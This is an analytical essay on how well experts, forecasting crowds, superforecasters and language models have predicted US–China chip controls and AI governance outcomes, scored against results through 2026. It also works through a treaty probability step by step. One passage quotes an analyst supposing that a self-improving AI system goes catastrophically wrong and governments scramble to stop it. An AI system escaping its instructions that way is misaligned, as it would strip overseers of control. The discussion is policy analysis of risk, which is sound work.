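People repeat predictions that events memorably refute, which probably explains why only one in nine of the gradable forecasts about China's progress was right. Schmidt's is well known because DeepSeek contradicted it so soon. The crowd forecasts are less prone to this selection bias because the archive also keeps the dull ones. *csetforetell questions* lists 28 questions open on Foretell in early 2021, including five on the value of US–China trade or of China's chip-related imports. The crowd's forecasts were too low on the four that resolved, and the staff voided the fifth over a data error. Nobody selected these questions afterwards for their low forecasts, but Foretell's staff chose the topics because tension was rising and might have asked different questions in a quieter year.

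**Generous grading.** Of the 35 gradable verbal forecasts, 14 were right in full, 15 were right in part and six were wrong. The share right is 40% if partial successes count for nothing, 61% if they count for half and 83% if they count in full. The rule for partial credit matters more than most of the biases above. Vagueness also helps an author's score, because loose claims earn partial credit more easily and ungradable ones, 11 of the 46 forecasts, drop out of the percentages.

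Shared sources may explain some recurring errors. The 46 verbal forecasts come from only about 30 sources, and Eurasia Group supplied half of the 14 on whether decoupling would come, so that group strongly reflects one firm's habits. Crowd forecasters also read the same text before they answered. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China be in 2022* (2021) told them that the pandemic had "further reduced trade" and that the crowd's average forecast for 2020 had been $506 billion, against a true figure of $560 billion. They still went too low. The background to the co-authorship question said that decoupling did not yet appear to affect research, and there the crowd went too high. Both errors were in the direction the text suggested. With so few questions that may be coincidence, but a shared prompt can produce a shared error even if its readers are unbiased.

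The pandemic upset the trade forecasts, the AI boom upset the forecast of American chip revenue, and Trump's return upset the forecasts of tightening. A single decade can't show whether forecasters would make the same errors without those shocks, and an older example suggests they might make different ones. The baseline that China-US Focus published before 2016 put two-way trade in 2022 at $1.6 trillion, far too high. Its forecasters had lived through years of rapid growth, the 2020 crowd through two years of tariffs, and the 2025 crowds through two years of new chip rules. In all three cases, forecasters seem to have assumed that recent trends would continue. This would explain the reversals in direction better than a fixed belief about China would, but it was made to fit three cases, and CSET's 16 questions give it no support.

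### Experts and crowds on the same question

Only two comparisons between experts and an online crowd are fair, and the experts did better in both. A RAND expert panel's forecast about Chinese immersion machines was slightly more accurate than the crowd's. Wolf was more confident than the crowd that Japan and the Netherlands would adopt new controls, which they did, but Wolf was a single specialist.

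In 2021, CSET surveyed seven semiconductor experts about how soon China could build its own lithography machines. The survey might have provided a third comparison, but according to the AI Futures Project, its wording was too vague to support a precise forecast.

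## How far to trust expert forecasts about AI governance

Two comparisons of expert and crowd forecasts about chips are too few to settle how much to trust a specialist's forecast of an AI law, a treaty or an export rule. Researchers have run larger tests of expert forecasting, mostly on other subjects, and experts answer questions about AI governance in one current survey.

### Where expertise has helped over decades

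Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully check until 2022. Forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test nuclear weapons and openly declare them within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Forecasters counted as specialists in a topic if they had worked on it professionally. In 1997, 11 of the 34 forecasters were specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in borders.

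| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: share of forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: average Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: share of forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 24% | 27% |

The specialists clearly did better on nuclear weapons, and they beat a forecast of no change by a wide margin over 10 and 25 years. They had no advantage on borders.

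Experts probably forecast nuclear proliferation better than border changes because a nuclear programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, which take years to build and which specialists know how to interpret. Border changes depend more on crises and leaders' decisions. AI governance involves both sorts of question. How soon China can build its own lithography machines is like the nuclear question, and whether Trump will trade away a chip control is more like the border question. This fits Tetlock's earlier research on forecasts of one to five years, in which specialists had trouble beating the base rate (how often an event usually happens) on policy changes and leadership turnover.

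The study is small, and its questions were chosen to give forecasters a fair chance. People spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero.

The results on nuclear war are a reason for more caution. In 1997 the specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance of nuclear use in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. A specialist who thinks an AI disaster unlikely, and so expects no emergency laws, could likewise look accurate for years and then be wrong in the year a disaster led to such laws.

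### Specialists and skilled generalists on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to predict threats to humanity, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts.

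Specialists answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the typical specialist or superforecaster was less accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

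The groups differed on how fast technology would move:

| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the results on four AI benchmarks | 24.6% | 9.7% | These results occurred |
| Probability that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | It did, in July 2025 |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
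| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Specialists in AI and in climate technology both expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, so the AI specialists' advantage seems to come more from a habit of expecting one's own field to advance than from superior knowledge. This matters for governance because many forecasts of AI law start from a guess about what AI will be able to do.

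Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's views about risks by 2100. A good record of forecasting chip rules a year ahead therefore doesn't show that someone's view of AI governance in 2050 is sound.

The same institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel had 339 experts, and about half of the spread in their forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Someone who consults only one expert will therefore see too narrow a range of outcomes, even if that expert reports their uncertainty honestly.

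In May and June 2026, the panel forecast whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Superforecasters also gave 50% by 2030.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count for the survey because Anthropic had already released both models. Panellists who expected an early restriction had named the EU's new enforcement powers, due to take effect in August, as the earliest plausible trigger. The closest event so far came from the US instead, through a different legal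 instrument, much like the misses on chip controls since 2018.

### Language models that predict which bills pass

Language models might replace some of this expert judgement. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of AI policies called PolicyCast and tested whether models could tell which of 99 bills had become law. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of adopted and failed bills that a model classified correctly. A model that always predicts failure scores 0.50.

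| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model reading only the bill's text | 0.80 |
| Rule using only whether the bill is a US federal one | 0.86 |
| Model also given dated earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several models combined | 0.96 |

The rule works because few AI bills get through the US Congress. The highest result, 0.96, is unreliable because 64% of the bills predate the models' training, so the models may have reproduced outcomes from their training data. The 0.89 result beats the rule by a net two to four bills, and hindsight may have affected it too. In a check of 50 policies, the team confirmed 289 earlier events, but 229 of them came from analyses published after the bill's date.

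Le and colleagues did not ask human experts about the same bills, so their test can't show whether models forecast AI law better than specialists. On general questions, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters perform similarly. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. In a live contest that spring, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions and still beat the best bots. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 such analyses, argues against trusting tests on questions whose answers are already known, because the answers can leak to the models. Le and colleagues' questions about 99 bills were of this kind.

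The most useful finding in the PolicyCast study may be that 14 of the 558 bills with AI in their titles introduced in Congress since 2015 became law, or 2.5%. An expert who predicts that a particular AI bill will pass should explain why it differs from the other 97.5%. The 2.5% rate slightly understates a bill's chances, since the current Congress has not finished and some provisions pass inside larger bills, as the Export Control Reform Act did in 2018.

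For chip rules, the benchmark is nearly the opposite. The Bureau of Industry and Security can issue them without a vote in Congress, and it published at least one major chip rule every year from 2022 to 2026. Predicting a new chip rule next year is therefore close to predicting the status quo, so an expert deserves credit only for predicting what the rule will do, including whether it will tighten or loosen controls.

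### How much weight each kind of forecast earns

| Kind of forecast | Where to start | Weight for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term event with fixed resolution rules | How often such events happened in similar periods | The most, especially for the median of a group |
| Slow trend | The trend itself | Considerable if the evidence is technical, little if it turns on one leader |
| Effect of a policy | A similar case without the policy | Some for the mechanism, little for the size |
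| Broad scenario | None available | None as a probability |

Short-term questions also let forecasters correct themselves. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd rightly cut its forecast of broad new American controls in 2025 from 55% in May to 10% three weeks before the deadline. Much of the value of such a forecast comes from updating it, and think-tank writers rarely update theirs.

Claims about a policy's effects are harder to check because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. In one pair of questions on Metaculus, 11 forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if Washington banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did neither. Washington met the first condition, so the site annulled the second question. There was no treaty, which is consistent with the 1% forecast but doesn't show whether the TikTok law made a treaty less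 likely.

The expert panel's conditional forecasts have the same weakness. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. At most one of those conditions will occur, so nobody can directly observe the $24 billion difference, the figure a policymaker would most like to know. An expert's account of how a policy would work may deserve some trust if the same mechanism has operated elsewhere, but an estimate of the size of its effect deserves little until someone finds a comparison group.

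Broad scenarios make the worst forecasts. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, asked foreign-policy experts about AI and world order in 2035, and almost all agreed that governments were failing to keep pace. Their companion piece, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, sorts the answers into four possible worlds. Governments could check whether a plan would work in each one. But events in 2035 will probably match parts of several worlds, and no rule determines which parts must match for a scenario to count as correct. CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that export controls would stay at the centre of policy debates, which would have been true whether Washington tightened or dropped them.

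Even careful surveyors can misinterpret forecasts. In the first report on its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute misread a question that asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of AI, and treated the answers as ordinary probabilities. It revised the report after readers objected, according to the comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

### Adjusting one forecast step by step

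In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) gave the views of fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, on 21 September, just before Xi's visit to the White House. Under a heading that there was no realistic path to an AI agreement, Kevin Allison wrote that he expected "at best, a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" and no signed agreement with meaningful breakthroughs.

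The part of Allison's forecast about the summit can already be checked, and it was right. Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Allison had forecast only the most the summit would produce, so the forecast would also have been right if the summit had produced nothing on AI. Other forecasts that month also allowed for a wide range of results. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping deal unlikely and narrower cooperation possible. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to count the two leaders out either, so no result could contradict it.

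The larger claim, that no agreement is realistic, has no deadline. Metaculus adds one in *US-China AI Treaty* (2024) by asking whether the two countries will sign, before 2030, a treaty that controls or monitors AI development.

1. **Find the status quo.** The two governments have never signed such a treaty, so a forecast of no change gives 0%.
2. **Find an outside estimate.** In July 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040.
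3. **Allow for the time that has passed.** The 19% covered four and a half years, and about three remain. If the risk is constant, the chance is now 1 − 0.81^(3/4.5), or 13%.
4. **Allow for the expert.** Suppose specialists would write something as gloomy as Allison's piece twice as often if no treaty was coming as they would if one was. The odds at 13% are about 0.15 to 1. Halving them gives 0.075 to 1, or 7%.
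5. **Allow for later news.** The dialogue and the incident channel are a little more likely in a world that is heading for a treaty. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 0.11 to 1, or about 10%.

The factors of 2 and 1.5 are judgement calls. Ignoring Allison would give 18%, and trusting him twice as much (dividing the odds by four) would give 5%. Some discount on his view is reasonable because the crowd of 2025 probably knew most of the reasons for pessimism, and because Tetlock found that specialists had little edge in predicting leaders' decisions. On the Brier score, a 10% forecast beats a forecast of zero if treaties like this one come about more than 5% of the time.

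None of the steps corrects for a shared bias in one direction among China specialists, because their forecasts since 2016 have erred in both directions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) adjusts its experts' answers for pessimism, but those experts are political scientists surveyed about American politics. Such a correction needs a series of past forecasts on similar questions, and nobody has one for US–China agreements on AI.

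The result could still depend on the wording. If the two governments formalize the incident channel in a signed text in 2028, forecasters will argue over whether it "monitors AI development".

### Whether AI changes too fast for past records to matter

Good evidence supports this objection. In the 2022 tournament, even the specialists gave only a 24.6% chance to what AI went on to do in three years, so anyone who forecast law from their expectations would have started with wrong assumptions about the technology.

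But the law has not changed as quickly as AI. AI improved enormously between 2018 and 2026, yet the American government still restricts China's access to it mainly with licences, lists of companies and the foreign direct product rule, all of which it was using by 2020. If the past is a poor guide, that also weakens the experts' forecasts, because their knowledge comes from the same past. The sensible response is to give wider ranges, forecast over shorter periods and repeat the questions often. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun repeating questions. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists again answered a question from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. A two-year-old forecast about AI law that nobody has revised should count for less than an equally old forecast about national borders.

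### Whether experts are more useful for explaining options

Much of what experts offer is explanation of options and rules rather than prediction. In 2023, Kevin Wolf pointed out that allies could restrict chipmaking equipment informally as well as by law, which was useful to a minister however likely each option was. Lawyers who can explain what a new rule covers on the day it appears are similarly useful, and readers can check their claims against the text.

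Advice about policy options usually contains forecasts. In the article by Lewis and colleagues, Emily Otto argued that either the United States or China would frantically try to stop a self-improving AI system once its instructions had gone catastrophically wrong, and that the United States should therefore bar its labs from fully automating their research. The recommendation depends partly on a conditional forecast of how governments would behave, and such forecasts are among the hardest to test. Advisers can help by separating what the law allows from what they expect to follow, and by giving a date and a probability for what they expect.

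A list of options can also be tested by checking whether it included what happened. Khan and Page's four scenarios for chips and equipment fail that test because none included Beijing's refusal of American chips.
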